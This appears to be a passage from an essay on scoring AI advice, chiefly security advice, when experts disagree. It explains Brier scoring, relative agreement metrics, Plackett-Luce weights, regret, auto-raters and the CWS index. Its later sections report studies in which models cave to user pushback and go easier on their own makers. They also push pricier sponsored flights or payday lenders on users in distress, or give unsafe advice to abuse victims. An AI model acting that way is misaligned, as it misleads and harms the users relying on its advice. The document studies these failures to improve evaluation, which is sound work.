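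If experts disagree about whether a person can carry out the advice, discussion can reveal that they had different people in mind. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, cites a similar case involving hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement reached 71% and local experts could resolve it by explaining the context. For security advice, the discussion should usually end with a more specific question or with two answers for two kinds of user, because choosing one imagined user and ignoring the other would not resolve the disagreement.

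A disagreement about how much an action matters can mix a question of fact with a question of values, and the two have to be separated first. Experts can adjudicate how many break-ins the action prevents, but not whether those break-ins are worse than losing a decade of photos. When the disagreement is about which harm the person most wants to avoid, as with the photo backups, the case against adjudication applies in full. Two experts may still agree on a label after an hour's discussion, but their agreement isn't evidence of what matters most to the person who asked.

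The pairs of experts who settled every scoring difference in HelpBench may have been dealing with any of these. A record of what each pair disagreed about would help show which. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer, shows one way to keep such a record. A senior blood specialist settled the disagreements and sorted them by type. One category was for errors or omissions that wouldn't change a clinical decision, and another was for different conclusions that would lead to different care.

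### Small gaps on a leaderboard

On HelpBench, Meiklejohn and colleagues compared the best model from each of seven families. Five of the seven scored between 82% and 84%. The researchers also report that the differences between versions of the same model, some only a few points, are statistically significant. Luck in the particular questions and answers is therefore an unlikely explanation for these differences, but they might not hold with different experts.

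Suppose a test has 450 yes-or-no items, experts are unanimous on 60% of them and evenly split on the rest, and one expert's answers are the ground truth. Two systems both get every unanimous item right, but they give opposite answers on 90 of the 180 split items. The two are equally good by the standards of the profession as a whole, but on each of those 90 items only one of them gets a point, and which one depends on the expert the researchers asked. If each of those points is equally likely to go to either system, independently of the others, the typical gap between their scores is about √90 ≈ 9.5 items, or 2 percentage points.

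Running each system a hundred times wouldn't shrink this gap, because the expert's answers stay the same. The gap could also be much larger, because experts don't choose at random. If the expert consistently prefers, say, short answers, and one system shares that preference, that system could win all 90 items and lead by 20 points.

HelpBench gives points for many criteria per question, so these figures don't apply to it exactly. But a two-point gap between models on a single team's rubrics is weak evidence that one gives better advice. HelpBench also has no second set of rubrics, so nobody knows whether its top score of 87% is close to the best that other experts' rubrics would allow or well below it.

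Large gaps, such as the one Kim and colleagues found between GPT 5.5 and Llama 4, are more reliable. A different panel might change both models' scores, but only a panel with very unusual views could reverse their order.

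## Scoring methods that keep the disagreement

When a test reduces the experts' answers to one label, a minority view counts as a mistake. Suppose six of ten experts would recommend a password manager first and four would recommend two-factor authentication. A system that starts with two-factor authentication loses as many points as one that starts with something none of them would recommend. Several scoring methods avoid this by using every expert's answer, though they require more experts and more arithmetic.

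### Predicting the spread of answers

The most direct method asks the system to predict how the experts' answers will be spread. Suppose ten experts each choose which of three actions a typical user should take first. Five choose a password manager, three choose two-factor authentication and two choose automatic updates. The system gives each option a probability, and the Brier score compares these probabilities with one expert's choice:

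Brier score = Σₖ (qₖ − oₖ)²

Here qₖ is the system's probability for option k, and oₖ is 1 if the expert chose that option and 0 otherwise. The system's score on the question is the average over the ten experts, and lower is better.

| System's probabilities (manager, two-factor, updates) | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.62 |
| 33% each | 0.67 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 1.60 |

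If pₖ is the share of experts who chose option k, the average is the sum of the system's error, Σ(qₖ − pₖ)², and the experts' disagreement, 1 − Σpₖ². The disagreement here is 0.62, so no system can average below that. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a system gets its best expected score by giving its actual probability estimates.

The table also shows that a system with no security knowledge scores almost as well as a perfect predictor if it gives every option 33%. It would do much worse on a question where all the experts agree, scoring 0.67 when a perfect predictor would score 0. A test therefore needs some questions like that to distinguish knowledge from hedging.

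Medical schools have met a similar problem with script concordance tests, which give a student a case, a possible diagnosis and a new fact. The student rates how the fact changes the diagnosis, from −2 (almost ruled out) to +2 (almost certain). The experts' most popular answer earns full credit, and other answers earn partial credit according to how many experts chose them. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated the score for answering 0, "no effect", every time. On a radiation oncology test, this strategy scored 52.2, slightly above the average of 51.6 for medical students on clinical placements but far below the 71.2 for qualified doctors in training. Removing questions whose most popular answer was 0 lowered the strategy's score, but those questions test a useful skill, recognising irrelevant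 information.

Researchers have given these tests to language models too. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a 2025 benchmark of 750 questions by McCoy and colleagues. The models often did worse than senior trainee doctors because of overconfidence, according to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*. Newer models may well do better, but a test with one correct answer per case could easily have missed this overconfidence.

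Brier scoring is awkward for chatbots because they normally give advice without probabilities. An evaluator can ask for the probabilities, but a model might predict experts' choices perfectly and still give users different advice. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers isn't a good substitute. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (2026) put 180 questions from a pathology survey to three older models, using five prompts for each. The 24 human experts reached agreement on 78% of the questions, while each model gave consistent answers to 83% to 100% of them, depending on its settings. Counting a model's answers would therefore make expert opinion look more uniform than it is.

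The spread of the experts' votes is uncertain, because an option that got five votes out of ten could easily have got three or seven from a different panel. For high-stakes script concordance tests, Lubarsky and colleagues cite an earlier recommendation to use at least 15 experts.

### Using the experts' own agreement as the yardstick

Relative metrics compare how often a system agrees with experts to how often the experts agree with each other. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed an early metric for tasks where experts disagree, such as interpreting medical images. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, developed two for diagnosis, relative precision and relative recall of algorithmic diagnostics (RPAD and RRAD).

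The researchers collected 360 chats in which a doctor, or a language model playing one, questioned someone playing a patient. Seven resident physicians read every chat and each listed three possible diagnoses, as did each model tested. A program then matched diagnoses that meant the same thing.

For any two diagnosticians, recall (R) is the share of chats in which at least one of their diagnoses matches. Precision (P) is the share of all possible pairs of their diagnoses that match. RPAD combines the precision figures as follows:

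RPAD = [(1 − H) × highest P(system, expert) + H × average P(system, expert)] / [(1 − H) × lowest P(expert, expert) + H × average P(expert, expert)]

RRAD uses the same formula with R in place of P. The evaluator sets the hardness, H, to a value between 0 and 1. At H = 1 the formula compares averages, and a result above 1 means the system agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. At H = 0 it compares the system's best match with the worst-matched pair of experts.

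Suppose three experts agree with each other at rates of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and a system agrees with them at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72. The system scores 0.66 / 0.60 = 1.10 at H = 1, but 0.72 / 0.50 = 1.44 at H = 0.

The table shows results at H = 1 for five of the eight models in the study.

| Model | RPAD, first diagnosis only | RRAD, three diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
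| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-72B | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Kopanichuk and colleagues consider the gaps between the top three models too small to matter. They also argue that a model with a result above 1 at H = 0 deserves a place among the experts. That standard is generous, because the model only has to beat the worst of the 21 pairs that seven physicians form. All eight models met it on first diagnoses.

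Even at H = 1, a relative score above 1 is weak evidence of greater skill. By the earlier ceiling calculation, the best possible relative score for a panel with 80% agreement is 0.89 / 0.80 = 1.11 if every item is equally uncertain, but only 0.80 / 0.80 = 1.00 if the experts are unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest. So a relative score that is mediocre on one test can be impossible to reach on another.

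A system also tends to score higher against a less experienced panel, whose members agree with each other less. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* (2026), dermatologists diagnosed nail disorders, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.46 among residents and 0.80 among nail specialists. A system that agreed with both groups at 0.60 would score 1.30 against the residents and 0.75 against the specialists. All seven physicians who judged the 360 chats were residents.

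Averages can also hide a weakness on clear cases, as they did with the chest X-rays. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) gives separate figures for easy and hard skin cases from clinics. Where a panel of dermatologists was unanimous, the AI's top three diagnoses included the right one 82% of the time, compared with 92% for dermatologists. Where the panel disagreed completely, the figures were 63% for the AI and 62% for dermatologists, so a single ratio across all cases would understate the AI's deficit on the clear ones.

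The matching program can add errors. It missed about 10% of the pairs of diagnoses that matched, and its overall accuracy was still 98% because most pairs don't match. One printed example counts pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition, as the same diagnosis. The study used Russian prompts, so this may be a translation problem.

This difficulty would not arise with security advice if experts and systems all chose their top five from the same list of 30 pieces. Precision would then be a better measure than recall. Two people who each picked five at random would share at least one piece 63% of the time, so recall would show agreement almost everywhere.

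*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a simpler version of the idea. The researchers set aside each of three dermatologists in turn and scored both that dermatologist and the model against the other two, allowing both the same number of diagnoses. This method gives two percentages that a reader can compare directly, and it doesn't require a hardness setting.

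### Working back from rankings

Experts often give ordered lists, which hold more information than a single choice. The Plackett-Luce model describes how such lists arise. Each option has a weight λ, and an expert chooses first place with probabilities proportional to the weights, removes that option, chooses second place from the rest in the same way, and continues to the end. If λ₁ is the weight of the option in first place, λ₂ of the one in second place and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

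P = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) × λ₂/(λ₂ + … + λₙ) × … × λₙ₋₁/(λₙ₋₁ + λₙ)

If a password manager has a weight of 0.5, two-factor authentication 0.3 and updates 0.2, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.30. The probability of the reverse order is 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.075. An evaluator starts with the experts' rankings and estimates the weights that would make those rankings likely.

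In *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) scored programs that diagnose skin conditions from photographs. For each patient, dermatologists had listed the conditions they thought plausible, out of 419, and could rank several as equal. A few lists can't determine exactly how plausible each condition is, so the researchers drew 1,000 sets of plausibility weights that fitted the lists. They then calculated the share of sets in which the condition with the largest weight was among a program's top three. The average of this share over all patients is the program's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

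For one patient, the usual way of combining the six dermatologists' lists gave the label hemangioma, a growth of blood vessels. Hemangioma was on four of the lists. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, was on five, although usually lower down. One program's top three were hemangioma and two kinds of mole, while another's were hemangioma, one kind of mole and melanoma. Ordinary scoring would mark both as correct. With the sampled weights, the program that left out melanoma scored 70% and the other 100%.

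At least a quarter of the cases in the collection had considerable uncertainty about the top condition. A program's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst sets of weights, and ordinary scoring typically gave higher figures than the adjusted method. When Stutz and colleagues also required programs to match the second and third conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the programs' ranking changed.

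A different panel could still produce different weights. The cases came from earlier work, and *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) reports how often dermatologists agreed on 620 of them. Two separate panels of three dermatologists agreed on the main diagnosis 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists.

The model also assumes that all experts draw their rankings from one shared set of weights. This is plausible when dermatologists are unsure about a blurry photograph, but less so when security experts belong to different camps. Suppose half of them rank a password manager first, two-factor authentication second and backups third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Although no expert ranks two-factor authentication first, the best-fitting Plackett-Luce weights give it a 41% chance of coming first and the other two 29%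 each. Fitting separate weights for each camp would solve this, but that requires enough experts to identify the camps.

### Measuring what a disagreement costs

None of these methods measures how much a mismatch with the experts matters. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) compared 160 chatbot answers with the majority view of a panel. Of the 68 that differed, reviewers found a safety concern in 49 and none in the other 19. Counting matches would penalise all 68 equally.

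Regret puts a size on each mismatch. The inputs are each expert's estimate of how much every piece of advice helps, the time each piece takes, and the person's budget. If Vₑ(S) is the total benefit of a set S by expert e's estimates, then

regret of S for expert e = Vₑ(e's best affordable set) − Vₑ(S).

In the earlier example with five pieces of advice and 60 minutes a month, expert A's best set was worth 90 points and expert B's was worth 95. The table gives the regret of four sets that fit in the 60 minutes.

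| Set | Regret for A | Regret for B | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager, two-factor, updates | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-factor, updates, links | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Manager, links | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Antivirus, updates, links | 55 | 10 | 55 |

An adviser who wants to minimise the worst regret would choose the password manager, two-factor login and updates. This is A's favourite set, and B thinks it gives up only 5 points out of 95.

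The two experts' best sets share two of three items, so they would give nearly the same advice even though their rankings differ widely. A puts the password manager first, while B puts it joint last, and the correlation between their rankings (Kendall's tau) is only about 0.2. Counting disagreements about order would make this dispute look much more serious for the user than it is.

Minimising the worst regret can give one eccentric expert a lot of power. Suppose nine experts share A's estimates and a tenth thinks inspecting links is worth 100 points and everything else 5 points each. The set with the password manager would then have a regret of 95 for the tenth expert. Minimising the worst regret would mean choosing two-factor login, updates and inspecting links instead, which would have a regret of 30 for each of the other nine. Minimising average regret would keep the password manager,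 because that set's average regret is 9.5 and the alternative's is 27. However, minimising the average favours the majority and can leave a minority with very poor advice by its own estimates.

Regret also depends on experts using points in the same way. If B doubled every estimate, B's regrets would double even though B's opinions hadn't changed. Dividing each regret by the value of that expert's best set fixes this. Getting sensible estimates is harder, because security experts have little data on what prevents harm. Regret may therefore work better for spotting very bad choices than for separating two good advisers by a few points.

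### Auto-raters that learn from a panel

Researchers can also build a panel's judgment into an auto-rater. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this and a trial of it on AI answers about the news. Senior experts first explain in interviews how they judge particular answers. A small team turns their reasoning into written standards, and other experts use these to label a set of answers. Engineers then adjust the auto-rater until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible, and test it on answers they had set aside.

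Other experts applied the standards fairly consistently. On the test answers, two experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 when sorting sources by type and 0.72 when judging whether an answer was neutral. On political lean they reached 0.65, just below the researchers' threshold of 0.67. The auto-rater matched the final labels with F1 scores of 0.81, 0.86 and 0.79 on these three tasks.

The researchers also had two AI coding agents write rubrics for source quality without the experts' standards or labels. The calibrated auto-rater had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on which sources were bad, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' rubrics. This shows that models don't reproduce a panel's standards unaided. The gap in agreement is poor evidence that the standards are right, because the experts counted all commercial and informal sources as bad, and nobody had told the agents that.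 Even the calibrated auto-rater's scores for the sourcing of whole answers correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

This method uses disagreement to improve the standards and then discards it. A senior expert settles differences between the two labellers. When a difference reflects what the researchers call "reasonable pluralism", a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. A 6–4 vote leaves the same label as a unanimous one, so the auto-rater learns to treat both labels as equally certain. For security advice, it could learn to rank a password manager first and penalise answers that four in ten experts would prefer. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this loss and plan to mark ambiguous cases in future.

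One remedy would be to calibrate a separate auto-rater to each expert, or to each group of like-minded experts, and report the range of scores. Each auto-rater would need many labelled examples, and contested answers may be the hardest to learn from. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), an auto-rater scored 0.93 on yes-or-no judgments where all five human raters agreed, but about 0.76 where no more than a plurality did. Some of that drop occurs because the highest possible score is lower when raters disagree.

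Models' ratings may also fail to show which items are contested. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* that models ranked proposals for reporting standards in roughly the same order as an international panel. But the models rated the proposals too favorably overall, so their ratings didn't reliably separate the proposals the panel endorsed from those it disputed.

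### When the experts are out of date

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward agreement with experts whose views may not reflect current evidence. For example, a system that confidently followed NIST would agree with none of the three experts who called it harmful to leave passwords unchanged, and would get the worst possible Brier score, 2. Its advice would also have high regret when calculated from their estimates, and an auto-rater calibrated to them would repeat their mistake.

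AI systems and experts can also make the same mistakes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested dermatologists on images of skin lesions that a set of AI programs had misclassified. The dermatologists were far less accurate than usual and didn't recognise a single case of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. A score that measured only agreement could have been high even though the programs and dermatologists were both wrong.

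Sometimes a model's answer is better supported than the experts' preferred one. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) compared the answers of four models from 2025 with the votes of a 70-member breast cancer panel on 81 disputed questions. On 40 of them, at most two models chose the panel's most popular answer. An oncologist reviewed these 40 and attributed 18 to gaps or errors in the models' knowledge, such as overlooking an important drug trial. The oncologist judged the models' choice defensible in 14 and their reasoning sound and consistent with the evidence in the other 8. These are one reviewer's judgments and open to dispute, but scoring by agreement with the panel would have marked the models down in all three groups.

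The objection is strong for questions of fact but much weaker for questions of value. Evaluators should therefore check factual claims against evidence first, and use the spread of expert opinion only for questions the evidence doesn't settle. They can help separate fact from value by asking experts separately how likely an attack is and how bad it would be.

Expert judgment may also deserve less trust on security priorities than on skin conditions. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein's finding that expert intuition is reliable when a field has learnable patterns and experts get feedback on their judgments. A dermatologist can learn from a biopsy that a diagnosis was wrong, but a security expert who recommends a password manager to a thousand people rarely learns how many thefts it prevented.

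### Who would set the weights

If some experts know the evidence better than others, evaluators could test them all on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who score higher. Such tests can find real differences. In *Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy* (2026), 15 dermatologists diagnosed scalp and hair conditions from magnified images. Residents included the right answer among their diagnoses 57% of the time, and hair specialists did so 80% of the time.

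Suppose two experts recommend regular password changes and a third, who did much better on the test, advises against them. With weights of 1, 1 and 4, the third expert's view gets 4/6, or 67%, of the total weight. But weighting only helps if at least one expert is right. If all three had recommended regular changes, no choice of weights would have changed the result.

Weighting experts by their agreement with colleagues could make matters worse. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared AI judges with each human rater separately, which keeps the disagreement. But the researchers first dropped one of their six raters because that rater agreed less with the other five (0.49) than those five agreed with each other (0.56). This may be a sensible way to remove a careless rater, but on a panel that still believed in regular password changes, it would remove the first expert to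 change their mind.

When a panel disagrees, some of its experts may be careless, some mistaken and some far-sighted, and you can't tell which from their votes alone. In *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning*, teachers reviewed the questions that had split an expert panel. They found data-entry errors, ambiguous wording and experts who were "simply wrong", and could tell these causes apart only by going back to the questions.

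Whoever decides who counts as an expert has much of the power over the weights. An AI company would have a conflict of interest if it chose the experts who score its own model. Goldfarb and colleagues argue for independent evaluators for this reason, but an independent evaluator also chooses its panel, and they accept that another equally qualified panel might give different results. A public body such as NIST, which publishes its reasons and revises its guidance, would be a better source for the factual questions. But knowing about passwords doesn't give NIST special authority on whether someone should fear losing money more than losing photos, so those weights should come from the people who will use the advice.

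Evaluators don't always have to choose one set of weights. Stutz and colleagues face a similar choice about how much to trust their dermatologists, and recommend reporting results across a range of settings when there is no good basis for picking one. The same approach could work for security advice. If one model beats another both when the panel's account-security specialists count double and when its privacy specialists do, the evaluator doesn't need to decide which group deserves more weight. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should publish both results and say which experts prefer which model.

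## Tests that need no agreed answer

An evaluator can find fault with an adviser without deciding which experts are right. Suppose a model tells someone to start with a password manager, but recommends starting with backups when the same person rephrases the question. Unless the two are about equally useful, one answer is worse, whichever should come first. An evaluator can also change one detail of a question and check whether the advice changes when, and only when, that detail matters.

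### Wording and order

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tests models with prompts that assume an opinion without giving evidence for it. "Explain why antivirus software should come first" is such a prompt, while "Should antivirus software come first?" is neutral. Six models responded to prompts about moral judgments, preferences and debates, and they leaned toward the opinion each prompt assumed. The effect was strongest when the prompt was phrased as a command.

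Telling models to resist being swayed by the user's opinion made some of them worse. Llama agreed with users even more, while two Claude models became more likely to disagree with them. Overcorrection is also a failure, because the user's opinion still affects the answer.

The order in which options are listed shouldn't change a model's advice. Before measuring how often a user's opinion changed a model's answer, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) swapped the options in multiple-choice questions and dropped any question the model then got wrong. Priority questions have no right answer to check, but an evaluator could list the same five pieces of advice in several orders. If a model mostly picks whatever comes first, its choice reveals little about its priorities.

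### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measured it in conversations where patients with their own beliefs about their illness objected three times to a model's diagnosis. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, had changed its leading diagnosis in 38.4% of conversations after the first objection and in 71.0% after the third. Most other models made most of their changes in response to the first objection. The share was 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.2% for Qwen3.5-27B.

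A test with a single objection would therefore catch most of the problem in most models, but it can miss a model that gives in only after repeated pressure. *MedPRESS* (2026) uses five turns, in which the user states an unsafe belief, appeals to personal experience, then to friends and family, then to articles or videos, and finally challenges the model directly. In a case about two products that both contain the painkiller acetaminophen, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers for three turns and then agreed with the user.

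A model that changes its answer after pushback may be correcting a mistake. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and pushback makes it abandon 10% of its right answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers and gains 10. If it had started with 90 right, it would lose 9 and gain 5 at the same rates. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that pushback produced more self-correction than caving when models had enough room to finish reasoning, and recommends reporting both rates.

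An evaluator can't calculate those rates for a priority question that has no agreed answer, but can check whether the user added a reason to reorder the advice, such as "my ex knows my passcode", or only objected, as in "I'm sure you're wrong". *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a test that labels each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell appropriate agreement from undue agreement. If a user says that losing their photos would be the worst outcome, an adviser who then moves backups up the list isn't being sycophantic, because the user is the authority on that point.

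A model can also fail on such questions by giving the same advice whatever the user prefers. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put the same questions to models on behalf of users who leaned opposite ways. In some cases, the advice to both favored the option the model had picked when forced to choose. This would be reassuring on a factual question, such as whether regular password changes help, but on whether to risk losing photos or leaking them, the model would be replacing the user's values with its own.

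It is less clear how much sycophancy harms people who ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in an experiment that talking to a measurably sycophantic model made people more accurate on questions with a right answer and made their choices more alike. Flattering language is therefore weak evidence of bad advice, and an evaluator should check whether the recommendations themselves change. More similar choices aren't necessarily good for security, though, since people who face different threats should often choose differently.

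### Bias toward the maker or an advertiser

A model's advice shouldn't change to suit its maker's interests. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. A model may describe its maker's scandals mildly because they are mild. But models from all seven companies discussed the same stories, so the researchers could look for favouritism without first agreeing how bad each story was.

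They found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers, but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The measure runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15. A bias of this size would be hard to notice in a single conversation. One weakness is that a Google model helped select the stories, which could have affected which companies' worst moments were included.

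Advertising creates a more direct conflict. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the operator's instructions mentioned the sponsorship. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on 12 models. The two flights had similar schedules, but the sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. Two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The sponsors were randomly chosen airlines, so a general preference for certain airlines can't explain the result.

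When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, these averages fell to 1.0% and 0%. A user who suspects a problem can easily do this, but most people have no reason to suspect one. In another test, the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored rate of only 4.7%, because the model classifying the answers used up its word limit before giving a verdict. Results can also depend on which chatbot, and which version of it, an evaluator tests. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions and found that ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. It also compared each chatbot with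 the version that programmers connect to. The websites behind the answers overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini, so an evaluator who tests only the programmers' version may miss what consumers see.

None of these studies tested security products, but the same approach would work, and nobody would have to know which product is best. For example, Google makes both Gemini and a password manager. An evaluator could ask Gemini and several rivals which password manager to use, and check whether Gemini recommends Google's more often than the others do.

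### What should change the advice

*SWAYed by False Premises* acknowledges that a model that ignored everything its users said would pass every test that varies only their wording or insistence. An evaluator therefore also has to check that advice changes when the threat model does. The simplest way is to send the same message twice, adding to one version that the user lives with an abuser who knows their passcode. Experts don't need to agree on a full ranking for either version, only that certain pieces of advice should rank higher or lower in one than in the other.

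Tabassum and colleagues classed advice as damaging if it told a victim to block the abuser immediately, delete messages, destroy a GPS tracker or reset a device without first considering evidence and the risk of escalation. Some of these steps are routine after an ordinary break-in, so when a test changes the attacker to an abuser, the AI should move them down its list or at least put a warning before them.

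Models have often given the routine advice anyway. Prakash and colleagues found 19 answers that recommended securing the home Wi-Fi when the abuser lived there or the problem was spyware, and 11 that recommended new passwords for accounts or devices the couple shared. Those models are old, but Tabassum and colleagues saw similar failures in later ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 advised unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover messages, without considering the risks of renewed contact. Neither team asked the same questions with the abuser left out, so their results show unsuitable advice but don't measure how much the models changed their advice because of the abuser.

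Vague answers can make a model look safer than it is. HopeChat, a chatbot for abuse victims, seemed to make fewer unsafe recommendations partly because it avoided specific technical guidance. Only 6% of its answers gave steps a victim could follow. A paired test should therefore check both that dangerous advice disappears and that suitable advice becomes more prominent.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that giving way to users is one case of a broader process in which models revise their answers as new information arrives. Its experiments removed a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models, and the paper warns that such changes risk making models less responsive to context in general. A developer who reports less sycophancy should therefore also report whether the model still changes its advice in response to relevant facts, such as that the user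 lives with an abuser.

### Steadiness and discrimination in one number

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines both requirements. Weiss and Shanteau proposed it in *Empirical assessment of expertise* for fields where nobody can look up the right answer. They argued that an expert should respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

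Discrimination is the variance between judgments of different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated judgments of the same case. In an invented example, two advisers rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend that each of three users keep passwords in a notebook at home. Both advisers rate every user on two occasions.

| User | Adviser A | Adviser B |
| --- | --- | --- |
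| Lives alone, worried about scammers | 9, 7 | 7, 6 |
| Shares a flat with friends | 4, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Lives with an abusive partner | 3, 1 | 5, 6 |

Adviser A's averages for the three users are 8, 5 and 2, and A's overall average is 5. With two ratings per user and three users,

discrimination = 2 × [(8 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (2 − 5)²] / (3 − 1) = 18.

Each of A's six ratings is 1 point from A's average for that user, so

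inconsistency = 6 × 1² / (6 − 3) = 2,

and A's index is 18 / 2 = 9. Adviser B's averages are 6.5, 6 and 5.5. The same steps give a discrimination of 0.5, an inconsistency of 0.33 and an index of 1.5. B is much steadier than A but scores lower, because B gives nearly the same advice to everyone.

Six ratings are too few for a real test, because chance alone would produce an index of 9 or more about 5% of the time, and 1.5 or more about 35% of the time. Some chatbot settings also make a model repeat its answer word for word, in which case inconsistency would be zero and the index would have no finite value. Describing each user in different words on the second occasion would fix this and also test sensitivity to wording.

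Evidence that the index measures skill is mixed. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested it on tasks with known answers. People's rankings on the index correlated with their rankings on accuracy at 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 for 12 golfers putting at a target. Closeness to the group's average answer correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.70 and 0.89, but that measure is no use when the group may be wrong or divided. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no significant difference on the index between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risks of flying in various weather conditions.

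These tests can rule out a bad adviser, but a good result doesn't show that the advice is right, because an adviser can be steady and discriminating but still wrong. A third adviser who reversed A's ratings, and so recommended the notebook most strongly to the person who lives with an abuser, would also score exactly 9. Weiss and colleagues accept that a high index doesn't guarantee good work, and that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score high. Tests of wording, insistence and commercial bias have the same limit, since a model can give everybody the same bad advice however they ask and whoever pays.

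### When the majority may be wrong

The same problem affects expert panels, whose most popular answer may be out of date. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each member for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more votes than the panel predicted. If 60% answer "yes" but the panel predicted 75%, the method picks "no".

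One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. Suppose 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know these figures, but aren't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is below the prediction, so the method correctly picks no.

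Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no items, including questions about state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals.

The mathematical guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- One of the answers is correct.
- Panel members know how the votes would tend to split if each answer were true.
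- Members' private evidence is independent, apart from its connection to the truth.
- They vote and predict honestly.
- The panel is very large.

The method tolerates some departures from these assumptions. For example, members who find the prediction too hard and guess 50% only pull the result back toward the majority.

Some factual security questions come close enough. Experts who know the research on regular password changes probably also know that many colleagues still recommend them, so the method could find the right answer even when only a well-informed minority gives it. But the three experts who condemned leaving passwords unchanged were unanimous, so there was no minority answer to find. It is also doubtful that experts who have all read the same guidelines judge independently.

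The first assumption doesn't hold for questions of value. Suppose 40% of a panel would put privacy first and 60% would put account security first, but the panel expected only 25% to choose privacy. The method would pick privacy only because the panel underestimated how many privacy specialists it contained, which is no reason to think those specialists are right about what a user should fear most.

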